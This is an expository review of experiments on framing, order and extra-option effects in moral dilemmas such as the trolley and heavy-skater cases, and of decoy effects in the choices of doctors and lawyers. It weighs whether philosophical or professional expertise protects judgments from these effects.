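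Switching from "Jim" to "you" may change more than the wording. Demaree-Cotton argues that participants know more about their own motives, abilities and likely feelings afterwards than about Jim's, and that some of this knowledge could be morally relevant. Tobia and colleagues reply that anyone who defends the philosophers this way must show both that the philosophers had such differences in mind and that the differences were real.

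It is also unclear how robust the effect is. Kevin Tobia, Gretchen Chapman and Stephen Stich found it again in a later study. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no significant difference between "you" and a named stranger across a range of moral cases, including one where about 200 philosophers read each version. Their samples were much larger, though their study wasn't an exact replication because they asked for ratings on a scale rather than yes-or-no answers.

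Tobia, Chapman and Stich also exposed people to the smell of a cleaning product. According to Schwitzgebel and Cushman, the smell influenced philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's, but again in the opposite direction. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, whose work Daily Nous discusses in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later tested five effects on philosophers in a single study.

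### From groups to individuals

Nearly all these experiments compare different people who read different versions, so we don't know how any one person would have answered the other version. In the 2012 study, 54 percent of philosophers rated Switch and Push equally in one order and 73 percent did in the other. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 19 in every 100 philosophers would have answered differently in the other order. The true number could be much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For example, if 40 in 100 philosophers would rate the cases equally only when Push came first, and 21 only when Switch came first, the totals would still be 54 and 73 percent, but the order would affect the answers of 61.

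Demaree-Cotton's estimate that 80 percent of verdicts would stay the same assumes that nobody changes in the unexpected direction, so it is a maximum for these results, apart from sampling error. Her assumption may be roughly right for Switch, where order seems mostly to make people stricter, but group totals can't confirm it.

They also can't show whether the same people change every time. If 20 percent of verdicts depend on the frame, everyone may be susceptible one time in five, or one person in five may always be susceptible and the others never. Demaree-Cotton raises both possibilities and suspects that the truth is somewhere in between. This matters for expertise because philosophers and laypeople could show equal shifts on average even if some philosophers had become immune, provided that others were unusually susceptible.

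Experimenters can learn more by giving the same person both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four kinds of framing effect, because they think comparisons between groups can't accurately measure how widespread such effects are. They concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. However, people may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would hide some of the effect. A long gap between the two versions would help, but some people would then change their answers for reasons unrelated to the frame. To separate those changes from framing effects, an experimenter would also need to give some people the same version twice and see how often their answers changed.

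## Moral dilemmas with extra options, tested on laypeople and moral philosophers

Most people think it is wrong to push a heavy man in front of a trolley to save five others. The philosopher Peter Unger argued in 1992, and again in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), that this verdict depends on how few options the case offers. If the case includes several other ways of stopping the trolley, he says, people approve of killing the man, even though they agree that the other ways make no moral difference. Researchers have since tested the claim on students, the general public and moral philosophers.

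### The heavy skater

Unger's main example replaces the push with a remote control. In Heavy Skater, a trolley is about to kill six people. You can do nothing, or you can send a very heavy man on roller skates into its path, which would stop the trolley but kill him. Unger reports that most people think sending the skater is terribly wrong. In Switches and Skates, you have two more options.

| Option | Who dies |
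|---|---|
| Do nothing | The six people on the main track |
| Turn the trolley onto a side track | Three people on the side track |
| Steer a second trolley into the first | The second trolley's two heavy passengers, whose weight helps to derail the first |
| Send the skater | The skater |

Most people now say that sending the skater is good. But Unger says that when people see the two cases side by side, everyone agrees that the act is morally the same in both. At least one of the separate verdicts must then be wrong.

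Unger gave the cases to different people in different orders, but he reports what "most" of them said rather than percentages. Norcross (2008), in *Off Her Trolley?*, gives rough figures from his own classes. He sent a random half of the students out of the room and gave the rest the case with four options. Of those who stayed, 75 to 85 percent said sending the skater was at least permissible. He then brought the others back and gave them the case with two options. In every class but one, 65 to 75 percent of this second group said only doing nothing was permissible. In the remaining class, a slight majority said sending the skater was permissible. All the students said the two middle options made no moral difference.

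### Liberation or fanaticism

Unger considers two explanations for the change. According to his Liberation Hypothesis, people's basic values favour whatever causes the least serious loss, but irrelevant features of the two-option case stop them from applying those values. The extra options remove this obstacle, so the four-option verdict is the one to trust. According to the Fanaticism Hypothesis, people's most basic values forbid serious harm to innocent people, but the extra options disorient them so much that they forget this, so the two-option verdict is the sound one.

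Unger prefers the Liberation Hypothesis, partly because he thinks he can identify the irrelevant features. One is our habit of sorting people into separate situations. Suppose the only way to save six people on a track is to cause a collision that sends two empty trolleys down a hill, across a road and into a yard, where they kill a man asleep in his hammock. Most people condemn this, but most approve of deflecting a stray missile from the six onto the same man. Unger thinks this is because the runaway trolley seems to be a problem only for the people on the track, whereas a missile could be anyone's problem. In Switches and Skates, the middle options connect the skater to the six. The people on the side track resemble the six, the passengers are also on the tracks, and the skater is heavy and on wheels like the passengers. People therefore see all twelve as facing the same problem.

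Unger also thinks that people care too much about how things move. They find it worse to set a resting person in motion than to redirect someone who is already moving. When the only middle option is to turn the first trolley onto the three, most people still condemn sending the skater, who starts at rest. But with that same option available, most approve of steering the second trolley, whose two passengers are already moving, into the first. They condemn doing so when the only alternative is to do nothing.

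A critic could accept that hammocks and wheels are morally trivial and still object to using a man's body to stop a trolley. Unger replies with a version in which the skater would lose only a foot. Most people condemn sending him when there are two options, but almost everyone approves when there are four. It would be odd to call someone a fanatic for taking one foot to save six lives, so the extra options seem to have improved people's judgment. Unger sees no psychological difference between this pair of cases and the pair in which the skater dies, so he concludes that the extra options improve judgment there too.

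If extra options make people attend mainly to the size of the losses, people may reach a better verdict when the loss is a foot and a worse one when it is a life. Wiegmann and Meyer (2015), in *When killing the heavy man seems right*, suggest a mechanism of this kind. The options differ in both how the harm comes about and how many people die, but the numbers are much easier to compare.

Unger anticipates part of this objection with a version in which every option seriously harms exactly one person. If you do nothing, one person dies. If you act, one person loses a leg and a foot, a leg, or just a foot, depending on the option you choose. Most people still approve of sending the skater, who loses the foot, so they can't simply be counting victims. But the harms are still easy to rank, and people may choose the least severe without considering how it comes about.

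Both hypotheses predict that extra options will make people more willing to sacrifice the skater. Experiments can test this, but approval rates alone can't establish which verdict is correct. As Wiegmann and Meyer point out, utilitarians will probably trust judgments about the case with several options, while their opponents will probably trust judgments about the case with two.

### Choosing among six options

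Wiegmann and Meyer first used Unger's own wording and asked 244 people, recruited online in Britain, which option the agent should choose. In Heavy Skater, 83 percent chose to send the skater, the opposite of what Unger reported. With four options, 75 percent chose the skater and 7.5 percent chose to do nothing. Among people who chose one of these two options, the skater's share was 91 percent, not significantly higher than the 83 percent in Heavy Skater. Wiegmann and Meyer suspect that Unger's text, which states the number of deaths after each option, had already led people to favor the skater, leaving little room for an increase.

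They then wrote their own version, in which a train is about to kill nine railway workers and an employee called Carl can intervene. The table shows what 82 people said he should do when he had two options, and what 86 people said when he had six.

| Option | Deaths | Two options (%) | Six options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a heavy worker off a bridge | 1 | 56 | 52 |
| Drop two workers through a trapdoor | 2 | – | 9 |
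| Steer a train carrying three workers into the first | 3 | – | 7 |
| Steer an empty train into the first, running over four workers on the way | 4 | – | 8 |
| Turn the train onto a side track | 5 | – | 6 |
| Do nothing | 9 | 44 | 17 |

Among people who chose either to push or to do nothing, the share choosing to push rose from 56 to 75 percent. The ratio of pushing to doing nothing therefore rose from about 1.3 to 3, which is a significant violation of IIA. Wiegmann and Meyer take this as support for Unger.

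But the share of all participants who chose to push didn't rise, so the result didn't violate regularity, and perhaps nobody changed their mind about pushing. In a third group, 86 percent said Carl should turn the train onto the five workers rather than do nothing. Someone who accepts turning the train but rejects pushing will choose to do nothing when pushing is the only alternative, and will turn the train when that is possible. If enough people think this way, the share choosing to do nothing will fall sharply when the extra options appear, even if nobody's ranking of the options changes.

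A further experiment with 169 people produced a much larger difference. Of those who saw the two-option case first, 29 percent said that Carl should push the man, compared with 71 percent of those who saw the six-option case first. However, the two-option group now answered yes or no to a proposed action, while the six-option group still said which option Carl should choose. The questions were not equivalent, so the rise does not rule out fixed rankings. In the previous experiment, where both groups said which option Carl should choose, 56 percent of the two-option group chose pushing. Much of the difference may therefore come from the new question.

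Everyone in this experiment then read the other case. Of those who had started with six options, 74 percent now said that Carl should push when it was the only way to save the nine, compared with 29 percent of those who read this case first. Both groups answered the same question, so this is a real order effect. It is surprisingly large, given that reading Switch first hardly changed verdicts on Push in Lanteri's experiment. Reading the two-option case first had a weaker effect, lowering the share who chose pushing from the six options from 71 to 47 percent.

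Unger would expect the large carry-over to the two-option case if the extra options helped people see something that they could still see once those options were gone. But people who had just chosen to push may also have wanted to seem consistent.

### Judging the same act

To find out whether extra options change people's minds about pushing, an experimenter can ask everyone to judge that act, whatever they would choose themselves. Dan Weijers did this with 468 undergraduates in New Zealand, and reported the results on a philosophy blog. In Weijers (2015), in *To push or not to push*, every participant read that a pedestrian had pushed a very large man off a footbridge to save five people, and said whether this was morally permissible. The versions differed only in what else the pedestrian could have done:

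- In the two-option version, he could only have done nothing.
- In the three-option version, he could also have switched the trolley onto a raised track, killing three large men.
- In the five-option version, he could also have switched it onto a track with four people, or pushed a large man who was holding another large man, killing both.

With two options, 41.8 percent said that pushing was permissible. Significantly more said so with three options and with five, and with five they were a clear majority. The difference between three and five options was not significant. A mere preference for turning the trolley can't explain this result, because participants were still judging whether the push was permissible.

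Participants may have called the push permissible only because it seemed the least bad of the five options. Weijers had some evidence against this from another survey, in which participants read about five bystanders who faced the same situation in different places and each took a different option. Participants rated how moral each action was, and pushing one man did not get the highest rating.

Weijers's result still calls for some caution. His starting figure of 41.8 percent approval for pushing is more than double the 11 to 18 percent in the published studies he cites. He could not explain the gap, although Wiegmann and Meyer also found unusually high support for pushing. Whatever raised the starting figure might also have made people more responsive to the extra options.

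An earlier experiment found that extra options can make people less willing to act. Shallow, Iliev and Medin (2011), in *Trolley problems in context*, asked 168 students at Northwestern University to rate each option from −3 (disapprove) to +3 (approve). Doing nothing always led to five deaths, and pushing someone always led to one. Some students could also turn the trolley, which killed either two or four people.

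| Options | Students | Approval of pushing | Approval of turning | Approval of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or do nothing | 43 | −0.70 | – | 0.19 |
| Turn (two die) or do nothing | 42 | – | 1.07 | −0.40 |
| Turn (four die) or do nothing | 19 | – | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Push, turn (two die) or do nothing | 43 | −1.33 | −0.95 | 0.23 |
| Push, turn (four die) or do nothing | 21 | −0.24 | −0.57 | −0.86 |

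Approval of pushing was significantly lower when turning the trolley would kill two people than when it would kill four. Shallow and colleagues interpret this as a similarity effect. In their view, turning the trolley onto two people is similar to pushing one, so it reduces approval of pushing, while turning it onto four is similar to doing nothing, so it reduces approval of doing nothing. The experiment shows that approval of pushing depends on what the third option is. It does not show that adding a third option makes pushing more or less acceptable, because neither approval score for pushing differs significantly from −0.70.

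The largest change was in approval of turning the trolley onto two people. Of the students who weren't given the option of pushing someone, 79 percent approved of turning it. When pushing was also an option, only 23 percent did, although just 12 percent approved of pushing. This shift may not be a mistake. As in Horton's case of the two children, the extra option would have achieved the same rescue with fewer deaths, and someone could think it wrong to kill two people when killing one would be enough, even if killing that one is also wrong.

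Shallow and colleagues describe a similar 2010 finding by Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser. When Huebner and Hauser added a second side track to the standard Switch case, with one person on each side track, fewer people chose to act. If "fewer" counts everyone who chose either side track, more people must have chosen to do nothing, which violates regularity. One possible reason is that the agent must also decide which person to kill.

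These results don't refute Unger, who thought that one extra option was too few to make people approve of sending the skater, and that pushing would be even harder to accept. People find his pushing case "absolutely outrageous" with two options, and he says it may take five before most of them accept it.

### Whether the added options were decoys

Weijers's option of pushing a man who is holding another man is a true decoy for pushing. It is the same kind of act as pushing one man but kills twice as many people, while doing nothing kills more people but doesn't involve pushing anyone. A commenter on the blog pointed this out, and Weijers agreed that a decoy effect might explain the difference between his three-option and five-option versions. But that difference wasn't significant, and approval had already risen in the three-option version, which had no decoy, so the shift didn't require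 one.

Whether the trapdoor in Wiegmann and Meyer's experiment is a decoy depends on what people care about. The trapdoor kills two workers and uses their bodies to stop the train. For someone who cares only about the number of deaths and about using people as means, this is clearly worse than pushing one man. But many people also object to the physical contact in pushing, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results for Push and Drop suggest. For them, the trapdoor is better than pushing in one respect, so it isn't a decoy. The side-track option has another advantage over pushing, because the five deaths there are a side effect of saving the nine.

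Someone who cares only about the number of deaths would consider all four added options worse than pushing. But this person already prefers pushing to doing nothing, so a decoy would not change their choice. Shallow and colleagues avoided decoys by making sure that no option was better than another in every respect. Most of this evidence is therefore about extra options in general and does not show a moral version of the attraction effect.

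### Moral philosophers

In *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020) tested Unger's claim on laypeople and expert moral philosophers. In their dilemma, a train was heading for five people, and the agent could save them by pushing a heavy person onto the tracks. Adding irrelevant options raised the ratings for pushing overall, and the philosophers were no less susceptible than the laypeople. Participants rated pushing itself, so a preference for one of the new options can't explain the rise, though it could explain the result of the six-option experiment of 2015. If the added options were like those in the 2015 experiment, most of them were not decoys.

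This is a problem for the philosophers whichever of Unger's hypotheses is right. If the Fanaticism Hypothesis is right, the extra options led them away from a sound verdict. If the Liberation Hypothesis is right, the extra options corrected them, but then their usual verdict on the two-option case, which many of them have used as evidence against utilitarianism, is mistaken. They could avoid the problem only by showing that the extra options provide a real reason to judge pushing differently. Kamm's principle of secondary permissibility doesn't provide one if the other options would kill different people.

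Horvath and Wiegmann followed this with a broader study, published online in 2021 and in print in 2022, which included a scenario designed as a decoy. They counted people as experts only if they had a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy and a specialism or competence in ethics. They preregistered the experiment, which means that they recorded their plans before collecting the data. As they explain in Daily Nous, they turned five well-known effects into moral scenarios and showed them to everyone in the same order:

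1. Focus described the same act as saving people or as killing someone.
2. Prospect was a version of the Asian disease problem.
3. Accounting tested mental accounting, people's habit of treating equal gains or losses differently depending on how they group them.
4. Perspective tested whether people judge their own acts differently from other people's.
5. Decoy tested the attraction effect, and one of its options resembled Push.

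In Focus, a man called Carl sees a shark heading towards five swimmers. He can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman who is in the way. Participants rated how much they agreed that Carl should make the noises. Half of them read a version of the statement that mentioned only that the five would be saved as a result, and the others read one that mentioned only that the fisherman would be killed.

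Horvath and Wiegmann randomly assigned each person to one of two conditions. They expected all five scenarios to raise agreement in one condition and to lower it in the other. Across the five scenarios combined, agreement differed significantly between the conditions among both philosophers and laypeople. The difference was somewhat larger among laypeople, but not significantly so. The table shows the result for each scenario. "Clear" means that the effect passed the usual two-sided test, and "weak" means that it passed only a one-sided test.

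| Scenario | Laypeople | Moral philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Clear | None |
| Prospect | Clear | Clear |
| Accounting | Weak | Weak |
| Perspective | None | None |
| Decoy | Weak | Weak |

A one-sided test counts only shifts in the predicted direction, so it is easier to pass. Horvath and Wiegmann had predicted the direction of each effect, which makes the test reasonable here. But if there were no decoy effect, chance would produce a shift this large, in one direction or the other, between 5 and 10 percent of the time. They also tested five effects in each group, so one or two weak results might easily be flukes.

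Prospect produced the largest effect, as one might expect from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results. They also found no difference between "you" and a named stranger, which agrees with the null result for Perspective. Horvath and Wiegmann think there is probably no effect of Perspective in either group.

Horvath and Wiegmann believe philosophers have a real advantage in Focus. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two effects are similar in size. Their test of whether the difference between philosophers and laypeople varied across scenarios fell just short of significance (p = .064). In the comments on the Daily Nous post, Wiegmann told Schwitzgebel that the Focus result would not remain significant after a correction for testing several effects, though the Prospect result would. He still expected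 the Focus result to replicate.

Another commenter suggested that laypeople's response to Focus might be partly sensible, because the words "saved" and "killed" could hint at what Carl intends. Horvath replied that nothing in the story suggests Carl wants to kill the fisherman. If laypeople read it that way, he said, they have misunderstood the case, and philosophers would still have the advantage of understanding it better.

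Horvath and Wiegmann always showed Decoy last because a case like Push can strongly affect judgments of later cases. But by then each participant had seen four scenarios that either all encouraged agreement or all discouraged it. Someone who had agreed with the earlier claims may have been more inclined to agree with the next, whatever options it contained. Some of the small shift in Decoy could therefore have come from the earlier scenarios. Showing Decoy on its own would avoid this problem, but the experiment would need enough philosophers to detect a small effect.

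## Doctors, lawyers and other professionals given an extra option

If expertise protects against context effects, it should do so when professionals judge familiar cases from their own work. Family doctors decide every day whether to prescribe a drug, whereas moral philosophers are unlikely ever to face a choice like whether to push someone off a bridge. Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2016) complain in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* that much of the evidence of bias comes from psychology undergraduates answering questions that need no expertise. Experiments that give doctors realistic cases avoid this problem, but some of the best-known legal research does not.

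### A second drug for a painful hip

For *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives* (1995), Redelmeier and Shafir mailed a case to family doctors in Ontario, and 287 took part. The patient had chronic hip pain from osteoarthritis and was due to see a surgeon. The doctors had to decide whether to start a new medication as well. When one drug was available, 72 percent prescribed it, but only 53 percent prescribed either drug when there were two similar ones.

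The share prescribing neither therefore rose from 28 to 47 percent. This violates regularity, so differences in taste between doctors can't explain it.

The second drug was about as good as the first, so it was not a decoy. Redelmeier and Shafir suggest that some doctors found it hard to choose between the two drugs and so prescribed neither. This is hard to defend, because a doctor who thinks the drugs are equally good can pick either and do as well for the patient as if only one had been available.

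They also tested 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons, who decided which patients should have priority for neck artery surgery, and 41 members of Ontario's parliament, who considered closing a hospital. Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions* reports that both groups moved towards the status quo or the most distinctive option when they had a third choice. For example, legislators were more likely to reject any closure when there were two candidate hospitals instead of one. Only 32 percent of the legislators replied, so their answers are weak evidence about politicians in general. Redelmeier and Shafir described such influences as "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions".

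*The Context of Available Options Affects Health Care Decisions* extended the research to 155 psychiatrists, 149 gynaecologists and 89 nurse managers. It used more realistic scenarios and varied how similar the two competing treatments were. It concluded that the available options affect professionals' recommendations. However, two later experiments with the hip case did not reproduce the original result.

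| Experiment | Doctors | Prescribed a drug when offered one (%) | Prescribed a drug when offered two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redelmeier and Shafir, 1995 | 287 | 72 | 53 |
| Roswarski and Murray, 2006 | 192 | 54.5 | 56 |
| Altinger and colleagues, 2025 | 402 | 57.5 | 67.8 |

Roswarski and Murray (2006), in *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, found that offering a second drug made almost no difference overall to the share of doctors who put off treatment. The doctors were affiliated with Indiana University's medical centre. Roswarski and Murray then divided them by whether they supervised medical students. Among those who didn't, the share putting off treatment rose from 33 percent with one drug to 63 percent with two. Among supervisors, it fell from 49 to 37 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

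Roswarski and Murray conclude that what doctors learn from experience and from supervising students protects them from the bias. The evidence is weak. Judging from their overall figures, only about a quarter of the doctors, roughly 50 people, didn't supervise students, and the rise in that group was only just significant (p = .040). They also examined experience, workload, fatigue and continuing education, and with this many comparisons, one may look important by chance. Even if the difference is real, supervision may not have caused it, because doctors who teach may differ from other doctors in other ways.

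### More suggestions, fewer opioids

The most recent experiment found the opposite of the 1995 result. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, gave 402 American doctors an updated hip case and a new case about back pain. In the back pain case, a patient asked for another three-day supply of the opioid oxycodone. When the doctor began the order, an alert suggested one or more anti-inflammatory painkillers instead. 30.5 percent of doctors switched to an anti-inflammatory when the alert suggested one, compared with 56.4 percent when it suggested two or more.

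(Altinger and colleagues misreport the 1995 result, saying that 47 percent chose a drug when offered one and 28 percent when offered two. These are the shares who prescribed no drug, in reverse order.)

Altinger and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the idea that extra options bias doctors towards the status quo, and it is good evidence against a general bias of that kind. But the number of options still had a large effect on what doctors did, so we should ask whether that effect was reasonable.

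The result doesn't violate regularity, since the share staying with the opioid fell when the doctors had more alternatives. It may not violate IIA either. With one anti-inflammatory on offer, the ratio of that drug to the opioid is 30.5 to 69.5, or 0.44. If the anti-inflammatories are equally popular on average, IIA implies that each further one should attract doctors in the same ratio to the opioid. The middle column of the table gives the total share predicted to choose an anti-inflammatory under this rule.

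| Anti-inflammatories suggested | Predicted by IIA (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One | – | 30.5 |
| Two | 47 | 55.2 |
| Three | 57 | 58.8 |
| Four | 64 | 55.2 |

The groups with two, three and four suggestions had fewer than 70 doctors each, so chance could explain the gaps between the last two columns.

But IIA is a poor standard for near-copies, and doctors may see the anti-inflammatories as near-copies. A doctor who turned down one anti-inflammatory in favour of oxycodone should usually turn down two. Altinger and colleagues chose drugs with similar risks and benefits and told the doctors to assume equal costs, which makes the rise of about 26 points harder to explain.

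One explanation is that doctors read a longer list as a stronger recommendation. The extra drugs would then not count as irrelevant alternatives, because doctors could infer from them what the alert's designers think. Altinger and colleagues suggest something similar, and cite an experiment by David Tannenbaum and colleagues on how order forms group treatments. When the form put aggressive treatments together on one line and listed the preferred ones separately, doctors were 11 percentage points less likely to choose an aggressive treatment.

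Another possibility is that doctors have favourites among anti-inflammatories. Altinger and colleagues drew each doctor's suggestions at random from a longer list, and say that this reduced the influence of personal preferences. Random selection stops one popular drug from dominating the results, but a doctor who trusts only two drugs on the list is still more likely to see one of them when given several suggestions than when given one.

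Women made up 58 percent of the doctors who had one suggestion per case and 41 percent of those who had more. Random assignment would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand trials. Gender alone can't explain the result for back pain, because even if every man and no woman had chosen an anti-inflammatory, the groups would have differed by only 17 points. But the imbalance raises the possibility that the groups differed in other ways too. Some of the imbalance may have come from excluding 49 people after assignment because they answered too quickly or failed other quality checks.

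None of this explains why the hip case gave three different results. Altinger and colleagues note that every option in the 1995 version included a referral to the surgeon, which might have affected the result, but the options in their own hip case did too. They also suggest that doctors now know more about the best treatment for osteoarthritis. The safest conclusion is that adding a second good drug has no dependable effect on whether doctors prescribe a drug.

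### When the extra drug is clearly worse

Schwartz and Chapman (1999), in *Are More Options Always Better?*, tested whether an inferior drug would act as a decoy for 40 internal medicine residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty. Each resident chose a medication for each of three patient cases. The residents showed the attraction effect, but the sample was too small to estimate its size precisely. With 20 people in each group, a drug's share would have to rise from 50 percent to about 80 percent for the difference in a single case to be statistically significant.

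For *Testing the decoy effect to increase interest in colorectal cancer screening* (2019), Stoffel, Yang and colleagues recruited people who had not intended to be screened for bowel cancer. Adding a decoy, an inferior alternative to a target hospital, raised the share who chose screening at the target from 39 to 54 percent in one comparison and from 37 to 59 percent in another. People who saw the decoy also found the decision less complex. This fits Redelmeier and Shafir's explanation of their own result, that a second option of equal quality made the decision harder.

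*Exploring the decoy effect to guide tobacco treatment choice* found no decoy effect when smokers chose how many counselling sessions to have. The decoy was worse than the target only because it took more time, and participants may have seen the extra time with a counsellor as a benefit. The effect depends on people recognising that the decoy is worse. Doctors may be better than patients at noticing that one treatment is inferior to another, so medical knowledge could make them more susceptible to some decoys.

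### Settlement offers and judges

In *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making*, Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky (1996) reported five experiments on legal choices. They found compromise effects and attraction effects, and called the latter "contrast".

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience Theory of Judicial Decisions*, describe one of these experiments in detail. The participants had to advise an economist who believed that her university had denied her tenure because she was a woman. She wanted compensation, a public admission of wrongdoing, and progress for women in economics. The university made these offers:

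- A binding affirmative action plan for the economics department, with no admission or damages.
- A public admission of wrongdoing and $45,000 in damages.
- A public admission of wrongdoing and a $35,000 donation in her name to her favourite charity.

Fifty percent of the group that saw only the first two offers recommended the admission with damages, compared with 76 percent of the group that saw all three. The third offer, the donation, is the decoy because the client could take the $45,000, give $35,000 of it to the charity and keep the rest.

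The participants in this experiment were Stanford undergraduates, so it can't show whether lawyers would make the same choices. A practising lawyer might know what such settlements are usually worth, or might ask the client which of her aims mattered most.

Bordalo and colleagues explain the result by salience, which means giving extra weight to whatever makes an option stand out from the average of the set. In their model, the money stands out in the $45,000 offer if the client values the affirmative action plan at less than three times the admission. Adding the charity offer raises this limit, so the money stands out for more people. But if the client values a donated dollar as much as a dollar in cash, the limit rises only from 3 to about 3.06, and hardly anyone's valuations would fall between those two numbers. If she values donated dollars at half as much, the limit rises to about 4.5.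 The model can therefore plausibly explain a rise of 26 points only if many students thought the donation was worth much less to the client than cash.

Judges have taken part in related experiments, though without an extra option. Bordalo and colleagues describe one by Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich, who asked American federal magistrate judges to award damages to an electrician left in a wheelchair by a truck with faulty brakes. Some judges first had to rule on a motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000. Nearly all of them rejected the motion, yet they awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1.25 million among judges who hadn't seen it. Legal training evidently didn't stop an irrelevant figure from influencing the awards. But a low figure can reduce an estimate without affecting how someone chooses between two remedies, so we can't tell from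 this experiment whether a decoy would influence judges.

Bordalo and colleagues expect psychological influences to be stronger in court than in experiments, because judges are busy and real cases contain more distractions. They acknowledge the opposing view, that judges in real cases try harder and have more time and information. Experiments with short written cases can't settle this disagreement.

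### Knowledge, practice and awareness

Researchers use "expertise" to mean at least three things: knowledge of the subject, practice with feedback, and awareness of the bias. A doctor can know a lot about painkillers without learning how a patient would have done on a different one or having heard of the attraction effect. The table shows which of the three each extra-option experiment compared.

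| Experiment | Participants | Expertise compared | Laypeople for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redelmeier and Shafir | Doctors and legislators | None | No |
| Roswarski and Murray | Doctors | Practice, through years of work and supervision of students | No |
| Altinger and colleagues | Doctors | None | No |
| Schwartz and Chapman | Residents | None | No |
| Kelman and colleagues, settlement offers | Undergraduates | None | Only laypeople |

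These experiments included no laypeople, so they can show that professionals are susceptible to the bias but not whether they are less susceptible than laypeople. Redelmeier pointed out that college students had shown the same bias in earlier research, but those students faced different problems. A direct comparison is difficult because most laypeople can't choose sensibly between two anti-inflammatories. If the experimenter explains the drugs to them, they no longer start the task from the same point as the doctors.

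*Human decision-making in medicine*, Roswarski's dissertation based on the same research as the 2006 paper, did include 145 psychology students, but only for a framing problem. Participants chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer, given figures for survival rates and life expectancy. The wording affected the students but not the doctors, and the two groups' choices differed significantly. This is some evidence that medical knowledge helps people use the figures instead of reacting to the wording. In another problem, however, the doctors showed a typical framing effect when the patients had haemophilia, though not when the patients were intravenous drug users.

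Consumer research can measure knowledge more directly, but the link Mishra and colleagues found between product knowledge and the size of the attraction effect is hard to interpret, because people who know a lot about a product often already have a favourite. The same problem affects studies of doctors, who may know more about painkillers than patients do and also have a usual prescription. To separate knowledge from preference, an experimenter could teach a random half of participants about the products, then test everyone on pairs they personally find hard to choose between.

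Awareness of bias is the easiest of the three to vary. In *Understanding and Addressing Cognitive Bias in Medical Education*, Hershberger, Markert and colleagues (1997) gave some medical students a seminar on cognitive bias and then tested them on medical problems. These students scored 55 percent, higher than both practising doctors, who scored 49 percent, and other students, who scored 41 percent, no better than chance. But this was a general test of bias, and the students who took the seminar may have recognised its purpose. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's work, philosophers who already knew about framing effects were no less susceptible to them.

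Redelmeier recommends that doctors identify the second-best option and check that the first really is better. This might help in his own hip case, where a doctor about to prescribe nothing would have to compare that with the better of the two drugs, and might then realise that either drug would do. The check seems less useful against a decoy, because the second-best option would normally be the competitor, and the doctor would be repeating a comparison that the decoy may already have distorted. A better check in that case would be to cross out the inferior drug and choose again.

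## Whether philosophical training protects moral intuitions

Around 2010, many philosophers argued that their training protected them from the distortions experimenters had found in laypeople. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, describes this expertise defence as the most popular way of defending philosophers' verdicts on imaginary cases. He supported it in 2010, but now believes the skill it relies on is "largely a myth".

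### The argument and its defenders

Philosophers often test a theory by checking what it implies about a case. For example, utilitarianism seems to imply that you should push the heavy man in front of the trolley, and many philosophers count this against it because they think pushing him is wrong. The expertise defence is about verdicts used in this way:

1. Philosophers use their verdicts on cases as evidence for or against theories.
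2. Experiments show that irrelevant factors, such as the order of the cases, change laypeople's verdicts.
3. Philosophers have a skill in judging cases that laypeople lack, and it protects them from these factors.
4. So the experiments on laypeople give no reason to distrust philosophers' verdicts.

Weinberg, Gonnerman, Buckner and Alexander (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, point out that the third premise is a psychological claim that needs evidence. But the critics also went beyond their evidence, because they had mostly tested undergraduates and drew conclusions about professors.

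Schwitzgebel and Cushman name Thomas Grundmann, Frank Hofmann, Horvath, Timothy Williamson and Jennifer Wright as philosophers who claimed that professional training helps protect against bias. Williamson and others compare philosophers with lawyers and mathematicians, whose judgments nobody doubts just because laypeople make mistakes in those fields. They also presume that professionals in any respectable field are good at their work unless someone shows otherwise. Horvath and Kirk Ludwig added that philosophers notice conceptual distinctions more readily than laypeople and better understand the purpose of a thought experiment.

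Philosophers reason better than other people on some tests. They are more likely to solve puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. The answer is 5 cents. Deanna Kuhn found that philosophy graduate students handled evidence and argument more skilfully than other groups, though she tested only five of them. These skills may come from training, or people who already have them may be drawn to philosophy. The expertise defence can work either way, but only if the skills also protect philosophers' judgments about cases from irrelevant influences.

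### What it takes to train an intuition

Weinberg and colleagues considered three things that philosophical expertise might consist of: better-organised concepts, mastery of established theories, and practice at thinking about hypothetical cases. They concluded that none gives good reason to expect protection from bias. Knowing a theory well might give a philosopher a settled answer to the trolley problem, but in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study, philosophers who reported a stable opinion shifted with the order of the cases as much as the others did.

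In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed two conditions for trusting an experienced person's intuitions. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those cues. Firefighters meet these conditions better than stock pickers do. Kahneman and Klein also warned that people's confidence in their intuitions is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

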